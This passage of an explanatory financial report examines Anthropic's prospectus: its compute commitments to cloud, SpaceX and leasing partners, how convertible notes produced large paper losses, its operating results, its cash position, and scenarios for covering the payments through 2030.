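| Chip lease under Anthropic Direct | $125.2 billion | Five years | No exit reported |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6 billion | Six years from late 2027 | Nscale fails to obtain financing |
| Lambda | $34.9 billion | Six years | Lambda's missed lease deadline |

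The amounts for the cloud companies are minimums, and Anthropic will pay more if it uses more, while those for SpaceX and Nscale are maximums. Any total that combines them, including the $893 billion above, is therefore neither the least nor the most that Anthropic could owe.

### Google, Amazon and Microsoft

The three cloud contracts are the firmest part of Anthropic's commitments. Sean (2026) calculated in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that they make up about 31% of the $895.4 billion and, if payments are spread evenly, cost about $34 billion a year: $16.5 billion to Google, $11.0 billion to Amazon and $6.7 billion to Microsoft.

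The Google and Amazon contracts each include a "true-up", which requires Anthropic to pay the difference if it spends less than it promised. For example, if Anthropic had used only $90 billion of Amazon's services by April 2036, it would have to pay another $20 billion and get nothing for it. Much of a typical cloud backlog can shrink when a customer slows down, as Sean pointed out, but these commitments can't easily shrink, which makes the contracts unusually valuable to the suppliers.

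Amazon's agreement is the longest of the three and one of the hardest to leave, because Anthropic can end it only if Amazon seriously breaches it and does not fix the breach. The agreement's $110.0 billion equals about 19% of the total backlog that Amazon's cloud business reported at the end of September, so each company depends considerably on the other.

Microsoft delivers its capacity in blocks, and Anthropic can cancel any block that Microsoft has not delivered. That right may prove useful, because Microsoft rents some of its chips from other companies and told investors in late October that part of that capacity was running late. It is not known whether any of the late chips were meant for Anthropic, whose contract was only starting in November.

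Anthropic expects to take more of Google's TPU chips between 2028 and 2031, at an estimated cost of $125–150 billion, which would more than double Google's $121.3 billion minimum. Anthropic left these chips out of the table of obligations, probably because the two companies haven't yet agreed on some of the terms. If the $900.9 billion doesn't include them either, Anthropic's orders and expected orders come to more than $1 trillion.

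### SpaceX

SpaceX disclosed in its own prospectus in May that Anthropic's bill was $1.25 billion a month. This was for capacity in two data centres, Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, according to Hill in *SpaceX IPO filing puts Anthropic’s Colossus bill at $15 billion a year*. InterCapital valued the contract at up to $45 billion.

By the time Anthropic published its own filing, the commitment had almost tripled. Forlini reported a series of deals between May and October for up to $120.5 billion of computing through 2029. Cape Fear Advisors put the combined cost of the two current agreements at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything. On average, that is more than Anthropic pays any other supplier it names.

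Either company can give 90 days' notice to leave, but only after an initial period. Anthropic could give notice on the first agreement from January 2027 and leave by early April. It could give notice on the second from March and leave by the end of May. After that, Anthropic would never be bound to pay for much more than three months at a time, or about $9.3 billion.

Cape Fear Advisors expects Anthropic to drop the SpaceX agreements first, because they are expensive and easy to leave. Anthropic says in its filing that it wants to replace short-term computing with cheaper long-term capacity as it becomes available. But SpaceX can give notice from January, and nearly all of the $213.8 billion of conditional capacity is not due until after September 2027. If SpaceX wanted its chips back for its own AI models before then, Anthropic would have three months to find replacements.

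SpaceX would lose a lot of money by doing so. Its third-quarter accounts list a "Customer B" that paid $5.03 billion, or 34.5% of its revenue. Bloomberg reported on 29 October that this customer was Anthropic. Anthropic's short-term computing cost $5.0 billion in the same quarter, which supports the report, though neither company has confirmed the connection.

It is unclear how much of the $120.5 billion is in Anthropic's published totals. The sum of $893 billion suggests that all of it is. But the 12-month figure in the first amendment was $69.8 billion, of which Cape Fear Advisors attributed $45.8 billion to the longer-term contracts and $4.3 billion to the conditional ones. That leaves $19.7 billion, presumably for SpaceX. A full year at $3.1 billion a month would cost $37 billion, while leaving both agreements at the first opportunity would cost up to about $22 billion. So Anthropic may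 have counted only the payments it can't avoid, at least in the schedule. The difference matters to anyone using the $70.7 billion to forecast Anthropic's actual spending.

### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic Direct is the company's plan to depend less on the large cloud companies. Under an ordinary cloud contract, Google or Amazon provides the building, power, chips and staff for one price. Anthropic instead arranges these separately. According to Forlini, partners secure the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the equipment in them. Anthropic expects the plan to make up "a growing share" of its spending on computing.

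Anthropic signs these contracts in an order meant to save money. A data centre takes years to build, so Anthropic reserves the building and the power early. It can order chips much later, and it waits to do so "until our specific compute needs are more certain", according to the prospectus as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. If demand falls short, Anthropic would be left with an empty building, which costs far less than one full of chips. At the Texas site, the rent for the building is about 11% of what Anthropic would pay Lambda for finished computers.

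The largest published item is the $125.2 billion chip lease, which costs about $25 billion a year, excluding interest. The lease is 14% of the $895.4 billion and more than one and a half times the value of the Nscale and Lambda contracts combined.

Forlini wrote that Anthropic began signing these purchases and leases around 30 September 2026. It must have signed some earlier, since the Apollo and Blackstone chip deal closed in June. The date may be the end of an accounting period, as with the $417 billion.

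The plan gives Anthropic more control but also exposes it to risks that a cloud company would otherwise carry. One risk is that the contracts differ in length: Global Data Center Hub noted that some power agreements run for 20 years, four times as long as the chip leases. When the first chips are out of date, Anthropic will have to fill the same buildings with new ones, find another tenant or pay for power it doesn't need. An Amazon cloud customer can leave that problem to Amazon once it has paid its minimum.

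Another risk is that the chips arrive before the power supply. Anthropic may then have to pay for equipment it can't switch on, depending on how the leases define delivery. Under an ordinary cloud contract, the supplier normally bears the risk of a delay, as the Microsoft terms show.

### What Anthropic warned investors about

The risk factors about computing are more informative than most, because several of them describe things that were already happening.

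Anthropic warned that it might not get enough computing capacity. It wrote that it needs "enormous and increasing quantities of specialized compute", as Forlini reported, and that it competes for this with some of the richest technology companies. In a November survey by the research firm Futurum, which Patience cited, 62% of companies using Claude said that usage limits or a lack of capacity had slowed or blocked their work in the previous 30 days, compared with 37% for ChatGPT and 32% for Gemini. Some usage limits depend on the plan a customer pays for, so the survey does not measure only the shortage of capacity.

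The amendment of 2 November added a risk factor about suppliers that need outside financing to buy chips and build capacity. If that financing became scarce or more expensive, Anthropic wrote, capacity it had already contracted for "may be delayed, repriced, reduced, or not delivered". The passage that Cape Fear Advisors quoted names no supplier, but it closely matches Nscale's position. A fixed price gives Anthropic little protection against repricing if a supplier can't build at that price and asks for more.

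Amazon, Google and Microsoft present a different problem because they sell AI products that compete with Claude. Anthropic called its relationship with them "multifaceted and complex". In a shortage, they could supply their own AI teams first. They can also learn from Anthropic's orders how fast it is growing and what it plans. All three own part of Anthropic and buy its models, so they have reasons to want it to succeed, though perhaps not to overtake them.

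Anthropic's main defence is to spread its work across different types of chips. It has spent years on software that assigns each job to whichever chips suit it, including Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs and processors from Nvidia and AMD. This makes it easier to replace a supplier that fails or raises its prices, but only if another supplier has free capacity, which may not be the case in a general shortage.

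Anthropic also risks ordering too much computing capacity. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that the company's bills are fixed, while its customers can leave at any time. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic acknowledged in the filing that it may have to pay for capacity it does not use, and that it needs more customers and revenue to meet its commitments.

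In December 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a company that orders too little computing power loses customers to competitors, while one that orders too much may not be able to pay for it. He said Anthropic therefore plans around a pessimistic forecast, near the 10th percentile of what it thinks could happen. Taken literally, this means Anthropic expects demand to be higher than planned nine times out of ten. That would explain why it ran short of computing power in 2026, but an investor can't check the claim without knowing the forecast.

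### What the filing leaves out

The prospectus does not mention Akamai, an internet infrastructure company. Cape Fear Advisors found that Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai, which the public knows only from Akamai's own filings. That is just over 1% of Anthropic's commitments, so leaving out the name probably broke no rule. Anthropic also did not name the supplier of its $5.0 billion of short-term computing, even though it gave that computing as a main reason for its third-quarter operating loss.

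The schedule gives little detail about the years in which the contracts are hardest to judge. It groups half of all the commitments, about $449 billion, into a single 15-year period, so an investor can't tell how much is due in 2031, when most of the large contracts are still running, or in 2041.

The size of the leases is easier to find than what they cover. The $125.2 billion chip lease makes up less than a third of the $417 billion. The rest must include many buildings and other chips, but outsiders can match only some of it to particular sites, usually because the landlord or lender has published details. Anthropic also blacked out the prices in the chip lease it filed as an exhibit.

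The November totals were out of date in one respect when the shares began trading, because they included Lambda's $34.9 billion as a conditional commitment, but Anthropic could by then cancel it.

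## Why the prospectus showed both an operating profit and a very large loss

Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026, yet its net loss for the first half of the year was $80.7 billion. The operating result is what customers paid minus the cost of running the business. The net loss also includes changes in the value of notes that investors could convert into Anthropic shares. The notes rose in value as the company did, and accounting rules treat that increase as a loss.

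News reports did not always make clear which loss they meant. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) was about the third quarter's net loss of $23.3 billion. A day later, Euronews' *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026) was about the same quarter's operating loss, which was about a fortieth as large.

### Revenue, costs and results

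Anthropic's revenue grew from $41 million in 2023 to $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to *Anthropic S-1* (Hetzscholdt, 2026), a ChatGPT-6-written analysis of the filing. Revenue in the first quarter of 2026 exceeded the total for all of 2025.

The 2026 figures below are unaudited. They come from Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) and the October filing, as reported by Rijo and by the research firm Sacra in *Anthropic*. The first-quarter costs and operating loss were calculated by subtraction.

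| 2026 | Revenue | Computing cost | Computing as share of revenue | Operating result | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | $3.4bn | 72% | –$1.7bn | – |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | $5.6bn | 48% | +$1.0bn | – |
| First half | $16.3bn | $8.9bn | 55% | –$0.7bn | –$80.7bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | $9.9bn | 58% | –$0.6bn | –$23.3bn |
| Nine months | $33.2bn | $18.8bn | 57% | –$1.3bn | –$104.0bn |

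A year earlier, in the first nine months of 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $2.5 billion and computing costs of $4.4 billion.

Anthropic did better in the second quarter than it had forecast. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO* reported that the company had expected an operating profit of $559 million on revenue of $10.9 billion.

Charges based on how much customers use Claude brought in $26.3 billion, or 79% of revenue, in the first nine months of 2026. Subscriptions brought in the other $6.9 billion. Usage can grow very quickly, as it did in the spring, but customers can also cut it without cancelling anything.

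### How a convertible note creates a loss

Suppose a start-up is worth $100 billion and an investor lends it $1 billion through an interest-free note that converts into 1% of its shares.

| Event | Value of the start-up | Note on the balance sheet | Effect on net result | Effect on cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The investor buys the note | $100bn | $1.0bn | $0 | +$1.0bn |
| The start-up's value rises | $300bn | $3.0bn | –$2.0bn | $0 |
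| Its value falls a little | $250bn | $2.5bn | +$0.5bn | $0 |
| The investor takes the shares | $250bn | $0 | $0 | $0 |

When the start-up is worth $300 billion, the right to 1% of it is worth $3 billion. The note is still a debt, so if the start-up carries it at fair value (roughly the price the note would sell for), it has to increase the recorded debt from $1 billion to $3 billion and report the $2 billion difference as a loss. When the investor takes the shares, the debt disappears and the revaluations stop.

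The start-up has reported losses of $1.5 billion in total, but the only cash that moved was the $1 billion it received. Its older shareholders sold 1% of the company for $1 billion, and that stake is now worth $2.5 billion. They would have given up just as much if the investor had bought ordinary shares at the start, but the accounts would have shown no loss, because a company does not revalue shares it has already sold.

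Anthropic raised a lot of money through convertible notes. Capefearadvisors noted before the filing that Amazon had invested $8.0 billion this way. Investors then valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May, so the notes became much more valuable within months.

### How much of the loss this explains

EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows $16.3 Billion First-Half Revenue, $80.7 Billion Loss* (2026) attributed $72.4 billion of the first-half loss to changes in the fair value of financing instruments. Sacra's corresponding figures for the third quarter and the first nine months combine convertible notes, derivatives and similar instruments.

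| 2026 | Net loss | Fair-value changes | Operating loss | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | $80.7bn | $72.4bn (90%) | $0.7bn | $7.7bn |
| Third quarter | $23.3bn | $21.9bn (94%) | $0.6bn | $0.8bn |
| Nine months | $104.0bn | $94.3bn (91%) | $1.3bn | $8.5bn |

The last column is the net loss minus the other two columns. It could include interest, tax and losses from issuing or exchanging notes. Most of it fell in the first half, when Anthropic raised $95 billion in two funding rounds, so costs connected with fundraising are a plausible explanation.

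The fair-value changes did not take any cash out of the company. Anthropic's operations brought in $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months, according to Sacra, compared with an outflow of $2 billion a year earlier. Mowshowitz put the first-half inflow at $3.9 billion, which leaves about $2.7 billion for the third quarter. Anthropic can take in cash during a quarter with an operating loss because some costs, such as stock pay, use no cash, and because customers may pay early or Anthropic may pay its suppliers later.

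Mowshowitz also pointed out that Anthropic had raised $141 billion over its lifetime and still had $131 billion. It had therefore used only about $10 billion of investors' money since 2021, while its net losses for 2025 and the first nine months of 2026 totaled about $146 billion. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) put the 2025 loss at almost $42 billion, roughly five times the 2024 loss. Most of the 2025 loss must have been non-cash too.

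OpenAI's 2025 accounts show a similar gap. According to capefearadvisors, which relied on press reports of the audited statement, OpenAI had an operating loss of $20.9 billion and a net loss of $60.4 billion. But the operating loss made up about a third of OpenAI's net loss, compared with about 1% of Anthropic's in the first nine months of 2026.

Anthropic may report one more very large charge of this kind. Its valuation reached $1.5 trillion when it set the share price on 18 November, and any notes still outstanding in the fourth quarter would have risen in value until they converted. If the first-half charge reflected the rise in valuation from $380 billion to $965 billion, the notes and similar instruments gave their holders a claim on roughly an eighth of the company. Revaluing a claim of that size one last time could easily produce a paper loss of tens of billions of dollars. Mowshowitz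 described the notes as already converted in practice, so the charges should mostly end after that.

### Why the third quarter turned to an operating loss

Revenue rose by $5.4 billion between the second and third quarters, but operating expenses rose by $6.9 billion, from $10.6 billion to $17.5 billion. Computing accounted for about $4.3 billion of the increase.

In the amendment, as Rijo quoted it, Anthropic attributed the operating loss "primarily" to $5.0 billion of computing under short-term commitments and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for a programme that matches employees' donations to charity. It wrote that the short-term computing "currently costs significantly more" than similar capacity under its multi-year contracts.

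Short-term capacity made up half of the third quarter's computing bill. The other half, about $4.9 billion, was less than the whole bill for the second quarter. Unless Anthropic cut back its long-term capacity, the second quarter's bill must already have included some short-term capacity, which fits with the SpaceX contract starting in May. Nearly all of the growth since the second quarter seems to have come from the more expensive short-term capacity.

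Makhana Mornings' *Anthropic results put compute contracts in focus* (2026) described this as a scheduling problem because customers are ready to use Claude before the cheaper capacity arrives.

The premium for short-term computing capacity could explain the operating loss without being very high. If short-term capacity cost 13% more than long-term capacity, the extra cost would be about $570 million, the same as the loss. If it cost 50% more, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion with the same computers at long-term prices. The donation charge was also large enough to explain the loss by itself, since Anthropic would have made about $1.4 billion without it.

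Lower prices also contributed. Nolan reported that Anthropic estimated that contractual discounts and price cuts on new models reduced revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. That is slightly more than the operating loss. But some customers presumably used Claude more because it was cheaper, so keeping the old prices would not necessarily have prevented the loss.

### Stock pay and donations

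Anthropic also publishes an adjusted operating profit, which leaves out stock pay and non-cash charitable contributions. In August, before the filing became public, Fortune (2026) reported that documents for prospective investors showed a positive adjusted result for the second quarter.

The adjusted margin fell from 19% of revenue in the second quarter to 15% in the third, but adjusted profit rose from about $2.2 billion to $2.5 billion because revenue grew. The difference between the third quarter's adjusted profit and its official loss was about $3.1 billion. Donation matching accounted for $2.0 billion of this, so stock pay was probably around $1.1 billion, or 6% of revenue.

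Investors disagree about whether to ignore these costs. Paying employees in shares uses no cash, but it reduces other shareholders' stake in the company, and Anthropic would have to pay higher salaries if it stopped. Donation matching is easier to treat as unusual because no customer depends on it. However, employees may well donate more once they can sell their shares after the listing, which would increase Anthropic's matching costs.

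Stock pay could also jump in the fourth quarter. Private companies often grant employees shares that become theirs only after a listing, so the companies have to record several years of stock pay at once when they list. If Anthropic granted shares this way, its first results as a public company will look worse for a reason largely unrelated to computing costs.

### The cost of training new models

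Anthropic's computing cost covers answering customers' requests and other work, presumably mostly training and research. Sacra warned that dividing revenue by this cost therefore does not give a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers.

American accounting rules generally require a company to record research and development as an expense when it does the work. An AI company that rents computers to train a model therefore usually has to record the cost straight away, whereas a factory owner can spread the price of a machine over the years it runs.

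This can make a growing AI company look less profitable than its individual models are. Suppose a company spends $3 billion training a model in one quarter. In each of the next three quarters, the model earns $2 billion more than it costs to serve. The model makes a $3 billion profit overall, but the company reports a $3 billion loss in the first quarter. If it spends $6 billion training the next model in the second quarter, it reports a $4 billion loss for that quarter, even though the first model is profitable over its lifetime.

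This is convincing evidence that Anthropic's existing models are already quite profitable, and that the operating loss comes from investing in better ones, only if Anthropic could train less without losing its customers. Competitors release new models every few months, and customers can switch between them fairly easily. If Anthropic has to keep training to keep its revenue, training is closer to a recurring expense than to an investment it could postpone.

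### Capacity that has not arrived

The contracts with Nscale and Lambda added nothing to any of these losses, because a computing contract normally becomes an expense only as the customer uses the computers. Most of the $895.4 billion of commitments in the first amendment also added nothing, for the same reason. Contracts that had not yet started did not affect Anthropic's third-quarter operating loss.

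Past results are therefore a poor guide to how these contracts will affect profit. The Nscale and Lambda contracts would together cost about $3.3 billion a quarter at full capacity. If Anthropic had paid that much in the third quarter for computers it did not need, its operating loss would have been about $3.9 billion instead of $567 million.

But the same contracts could have made the quarter profitable. If short-term capacity costs 50% more than long-term capacity, the two sites could have replaced all $5.0 billion of short-term capacity for $3.3 billion, and Anthropic would have had an operating profit of about $1.1 billion. The effect on profit depends on whether the new capacity replaces expensive computers, serves new customers or stands idle.

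### How close is Anthropic to breaking even?

Mowshowitz called Anthropic profitable because its cash flow was positive and he considered its net loss a paper loss. He wrote this on 28 October, five days before Anthropic published its third-quarter operating loss, but the later figures do not contradict him much. The operating loss for the first nine months was $1.3 billion, or 4% of revenue, which was less than the donation charge. Computing costs had also fallen from 172% of revenue to 57% within a year. These results suggest that Anthropic is close to covering its present costs, including training.

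Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, was more cautious, describing "a thriving business" with "a $441 billion asterisk". The asterisk refers to the future commitments, and $441 billion was one of the lower totals reported after the October filing. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reported that the November total excluded another $150–175 billion of estimated computing payments. This looks like an updated estimate for the additional Google chips, which Anthropic had put at $125–150 billion in October.

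The quarterly figures partly support the caution. Computing costs rose by about 32 cents for every extra dollar of revenue between the first and second quarters, and by 80 cents between the second and third. Two quarterly changes are too few to establish a trend, but they show how quickly the second quarter's profit could disappear. The bills due between late 2027 and the end of 2030 average about three times the third quarter's annualized computing costs a year.

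The short-term computing is also an ongoing cost. At full capacity, the two SpaceX agreements will cost about $9.3 billion a quarter, and Anthropic can't leave the first of them before April 2027. If SpaceX delivers on time, Anthropic could soon spend almost twice as much on short-term capacity as it did in the third quarter.

Sacra estimated that Anthropic's annualized revenue had reached $80 billion by the end of October, or $20 billion a quarter. That would be $3 billion more than in the third quarter, but the SpaceX agreements alone could add as much as $4.3 billion in costs. Anthropic could therefore report further operating losses in the next two quarters even if demand for Claude stays strong. Those losses would still not include any costs for the buildings in West Virginia and Texas.

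## Whether Anthropic can pay for what it has ordered

Anthropic can almost certainly pay its computing bills for the next year. It expects $70.7 billion of its commitments to fall due by the end of September 2027, and it has about $240 billion in cash after its share sales. The later years are harder to judge, because payments will average $117 billion a year from late 2027 to the end of 2030, while Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 came in at an annual rate of about $68 billion.

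### Cash, debt and the share sales

Anthropic had $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, according to Tully, who took the figure from the October filing. Mowshowitz put the money on hand at $131 billion, perhaps because he included longer-term investments. The calculations below use the lower figure.

Reported proceeds from the public share sale also vary. The Associated Press report *Anthropic to debut on Wall Street with a $1.5 trillion valuation* (Ortutay, 2026) gave $81 billion, which includes about $2 billion for existing shareholders and excludes the banks' extra shares. The table uses the $91.6 billion that Anthropic received before fees.

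| Source of money | Amount | What Anthropic can use it for |
|---|---|---|
| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June | $122 billion | Anything |
| Cash from operations, third quarter | About $2.7 billion | Anything |
| Public share sale | $91.6 billion | Anything |
| Private share sale to seven technology companies | $26.0 billion | Anything |
| Revolving credit line | Probably more than $10 billion | Short-term needs; Anthropic has to repay it |
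| Broadcom notes | Up to $42 billion | Rent for Broadcom's chips only |
| Google funding | $20–30 billion | Depends on revenue targets |
| Amazon credit facility | Up to $15 billion | Opens as Amazon delivers capacity |

The first four rows add up to $242 billion, or roughly $240 billion after fees. Anthropic never has to repay the money from the share sales, so that money protects it against a shortfall better than a loan of the same size would.

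Anthropic has borrowed little in its own name. Ortutay reported debt of $6.2 billion, which the company calls "substantial" in its filings, but its cash is now almost 40 times as much. In August, banks were competing to provide a revolving credit line, from which a company can borrow, repay and borrow again. Reuters' *Anthropic's pre-IPO credit facility set to exceed $10 billion, Bloomberg News reports* (2026) reported a target of roughly $10 billion, with the final amount expected to be higher. The credit line would still cover less than two months of the next year's commitments.

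Anthropic's business has started to bring in cash. Tully calculated that its free cash flow (cash from operations minus spending on property and equipment) was about $3.45 billion in the first half of 2026. Its commitments for the next 12 months are about 20 times that.

### What the suppliers' money is worth

Forlini listed $42 billion of potential financing from Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. Each company's money comes with restrictions, so this $77 billion should not be added to Anthropic's cash.

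Anthropic will never receive Broadcom's $42 billion as cash, because it can use the notes only to postpone chip rent. Rijo reports that the notes usually carry 9% interest, which rises to 13% for those issued during what the contract calls a "Breach Period". If Anthropic had the full $42 billion outstanding for a year, it would owe $3.9 billion in interest at 9%, or $5.7 billion at 13%.

**Google's funding** is less clear. Forlini gives a figure of $20 billion, while Rijo reports that Google can tie $30 billion to revenue targets. They may be counting different parts of the same agreement. Anthropic blacked out the targets, so investors can't tell how likely Anthropic is to meet them. Money that depends on revenue would also be hardest to get when sales were disappointing, which is when Anthropic would need it most.

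Amazon's credit facility for Anthropic had $15 billion remaining in July, according to AllMind. The money becomes available as Amazon meets milestones for delivering computing capacity, capefearadvisors reported, and the facility expires 30 months after Anthropic's listing, which would put the expiry in May 2029. The facility could help Anthropic pay for capacity as it arrives, but it will end before some of the most expensive years are over.

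Other lenders have financed equipment and buildings that Anthropic rents. Epoch AI identified nearly $50 billion of such debt, including about $35 billion for Google's chips. Investors arranged much of it in early 2026, before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply, so they were lending against growth that had not happened yet. The $63 billion deal in October was in addition to that. If the chips in that deal turn out to be worth too little, Broadcom protects the lenders who are first in line for repayment. Blackstone has committed money to the riskier portion, which is repaid after those lenders.

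None of this debt gives Anthropic cash to pay its rent, but it does make Broadcom very important to Anthropic. Broadcom supplies chips, supports the lenders and would accept notes in place of rent. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that these roles create "potential conflicts of interest" that could affect its access to computing power. For example, if Anthropic disputed Broadcom's prices, it would be arguing with a company it might need to ask for credit.

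### A coverage test for the next year

The calculations in this section and the next are illustrations, not forecasts.

Rijo reported that Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.956 billion. At that rate, it would bring in $67.8 billion a year. The commitments due over the next 12 months total $70.7 billion, so without any growth, Anthropic would owe 4% more for computing and infrastructure than its customers paid it.

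Anthropic also has to pay its staff and other bills. Costs other than computing came to about $7.6 billion in the third quarter, but about $3.1 billion of that was stock pay and donation matching, which used no cash. The remaining $4.5 billion a quarter is $18 billion a year. With no growth, Anthropic would be about $21 billion short over the year.

The shortfall could be larger because the $70.7 billion may include only the SpaceX payments that Anthropic can't avoid. Keeping all of SpaceX's capacity for the whole year at the full price would add about $17 billion. Even a $38 billion shortfall would use only 16% of Anthropic's cash.

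Revenue has kept growing, too. If it had reached $80 billion a year by the end of October, as Sacra estimated, the commitments would be 88% of revenue. Anthropic could still make a loss in the next year, but it is in no danger of running out of money.

### How fast revenue has to grow by 2030

Anthropic has $451.6 billion of payments due between October 2026 and the end of 2030, an average of about $106 billion a year. The revenue it needs to cover them depends on the share of its revenue it can spend on computing. That share was 48% in the second quarter and 58% in the third.

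The table shows how fast revenue would have to grow, at a steady rate from the third quarter's pace, for the payments to take up the given share of total revenue over the whole period.

| Computing's share of revenue | Average revenue needed per year | Compared with third-quarter pace | Growth needed per year | Annual pace at the end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $177 billion | 2.6 times | 49% | $367 billion |
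| 50% | $213 billion | 3.1 times | 59% | $487 billion |
| 40% | $266 billion | 3.9 times | 72% | $680 billion |

If Anthropic spends a smaller share of its revenue on computing, it needs more revenue to cover the same bill. At 40%, it would be much more profitable than at 60%, but it would need $2.50 of revenue for every dollar of computing instead of $1.67.

Growth of 59% a year is about 12% a quarter. Anthropic grew by 47% between the second and third quarters, which was already a slowdown, so its growth could slow much further and still be on track. Keeping this up for four years would be difficult. In 2030 alone, Anthropic would have to add about $180 billion of annual revenue, bringing its total above the roughly $400 billion that Google's parent company, Alphabet, took in during 2025.

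The table leaves out the additional Google chips that Anthropic expects to order, which would cost an estimated $150–175 billion. If $112 billion of that came due by the end of 2030, the growth needed at a 50% share would rise from 59% to 72%. But some of the payments in the table are for conditional contracts that may never take effect.

The Nscale and Lambda contracts are a fairly small part of this problem. The two sites would cost a combined $13.3 billion a year, which would require $26.6 billion of revenue if Anthropic spent half of it on computing. Anthropic's revenue is already more than twice that, although it has promised much of the money to other suppliers.

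### Ordering too much or too little

Anthropic pays for idle machines if it orders too much computing power, and turns customers away or rents more at short notice if it orders too little. A simple way to compare these mistakes is to assume that computing is the only cost and takes half of revenue, so each dollar of capacity supports two dollars of sales.

Anthropic loses a dollar for every dollar of capacity it buys and doesn't use. For every dollar of capacity it needs but didn't buy, it loses two dollars of sales and saves the dollar the capacity would have cost, a net loss of one dollar. Because the two mistakes cost the same, the best order is the amount that demand is equally likely to exceed or fall short of.

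Economists call this the newsvendor problem, after a seller who has to buy newspapers in the morning without knowing how many people will want one. The best order is smaller when computing takes a larger share of revenue, because each sale is less profitable. If computing takes 40% of revenue, Anthropic should order enough to meet demand in 60% of possible outcomes, but if it takes 60%, Anthropic should order enough for only 40% of them.

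Dario Amodei's policy of planning near the 10th percentile of possible demand is much more cautious. The model supports such a low order only if running short is cheap. If Anthropic could always rent extra computers for 13% more than the long-term price, being a dollar short would cost 13 cents, and the best order would be near the 12th percentile. With a 50% premium, the best order would be at the 33rd percentile.

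The expensive short-term capacity and customers' reports of usage limits suggest that Anthropic ordered too little for 2026. But the model covers only one period, and computing contracts last for years. Some extra caution is reasonable because a company can sign another contract if it orders too little, but may go bankrupt if it orders far too much. However, customers who leave for a competitor because of a shortage may not return.

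Idle machines are also less wasteful for an AI developer than unsold newspapers are for a newsvendor, because Anthropic could use the machines to train models or run experiments. That might increase later revenue, but it would not help pay the current month's rent.

### How Anthropic defends its orders

Amodei argues that Anthropic has been careful and that its orders, though they look enormous from outside, are meant to be affordable even if demand is lower than expected. According to the prospectus, multi-year contracts are also cheaper than short-term ones. Anthropic expects its plan to lease chips and arrange data centres itself to bring "long-term economic advantages", Forlini reported.

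The third quarter's operating loss supports the cost argument but doesn't show how many years ahead Anthropic should order. A six-year contract can be cheaper per hour than a three-month one and still be a bad deal if the customer needs the computers for only three years.

Anthropic also wants computing power for research. Mowshowitz describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to help build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it doesn't. On that view, ordering too little is dangerous even if Anthropic can serve every customer, because a competitor with more computers could improve its models faster.

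Investors will find this part of the defence harder to check. They can see each quarter whether customers are spending more, but a research programme may use tens of billions of dollars of computing before anyone knows whether it has worked. Competitors can make the same argument, and if they all order more computing for research, it may not give any of them an advantage.

### Ways out

Anthropic could end some of its contracts early if revenue disappoints. Tully added up seven agreements worth $630 billion and reported that 70% of this, the $441 billion in his headline, was non-cancellable. The SpaceX contracts probably account for up to $120.5 billion of the remaining $189 billion.

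**Leaving SpaceX** would be the quickest way to save money, and Anthropic can do it from the spring of 2027. It would save about $37 billion a year at full capacity, nearly enough to cover the $38 billion shortfall in the no-growth example above. But Anthropic would also lose a large part of its computing capacity, so leaving makes sense only if demand is weak or cheaper computers are available.

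**Conditional contracts** could reduce Anthropic's commitments by up to $213.8 billion if they fell through, though hardly any of that reduction would come before October 2027. If all of them did, and half of their cost had been due by the end of 2030, Anthropic would need to grow about 44% a year at a 50% share, rather than 59%. Anthropic can't freely choose this outcome, because some of the conditions depend on its suppliers. It is currently free to cancel Lambda's contract, however, which would save about $5.8 billion a year once the Texas site was in full use.

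**Reselling capacity** is possible in principle. SpaceX, which has its own AI models, rents computers to Anthropic, a competitor. Whether Anthropic may do the same depends on contracts that are mostly private. The price would probably be low, because Anthropic would be most likely to resell in a slump, when other AI companies might also have spare computers. If it could rent out the whole Nscale building at half price, it would recover about $3.7 billion of the $7.4 billion a year. Robert Leitao of Rothschild & Co described the industry's financing to Reuters as "quite a concentrated bet" on the revenue of two companies, so there may be few large customers to take over unwanted capacity.

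**Renegotiation** could help more, because several suppliers rely heavily on Anthropic. It accounts for as much as 43% of Nscale's contract value and, according to KSL, should become Broadcom's largest computing customer in 2027. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Broadcom also own Anthropic shares or notes, which would lose value if they pushed it into bankruptcy. They would have good reason to accept lower payments or a longer schedule.

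Lenders would make this harder, because the companies that buy chips for Anthropic use its rent to repay their own debts and can't agree to a lower rent without their lenders' consent. Since a missed payment could make much of the Broadcom rent due at once, Anthropic would need to start negotiating well before it ran short of cash, while it could still threaten to order its next computers elsewhere.

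### The case against Anthropic's orders

Kahn makes the sceptics' main point, which is that Anthropic must pay fixed bills while its customers are free to leave. Tully adds that Anthropic's new approach to data centres could require much more capital, because chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. Ortutay expects Anthropic to use up its cash quickly if it cannot raise more soon, and notes that borrowing has become more expensive.

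To test this, suppose that Anthropic starts with $240 billion, raises nothing more, and makes all its committed payments but buys no other computing. Suppose also that its revenue and other cash costs stay at their third-quarter level.

| Revenue from October 2026 | When the cash runs out |
|---|---|
| Stays at $67.8 billion a year | Around the end of 2030 |
| Falls by half immediately | Around the middle of 2029 |
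| Stays at $67.8 billion, but without the 2026 share sales | Spring 2029 |

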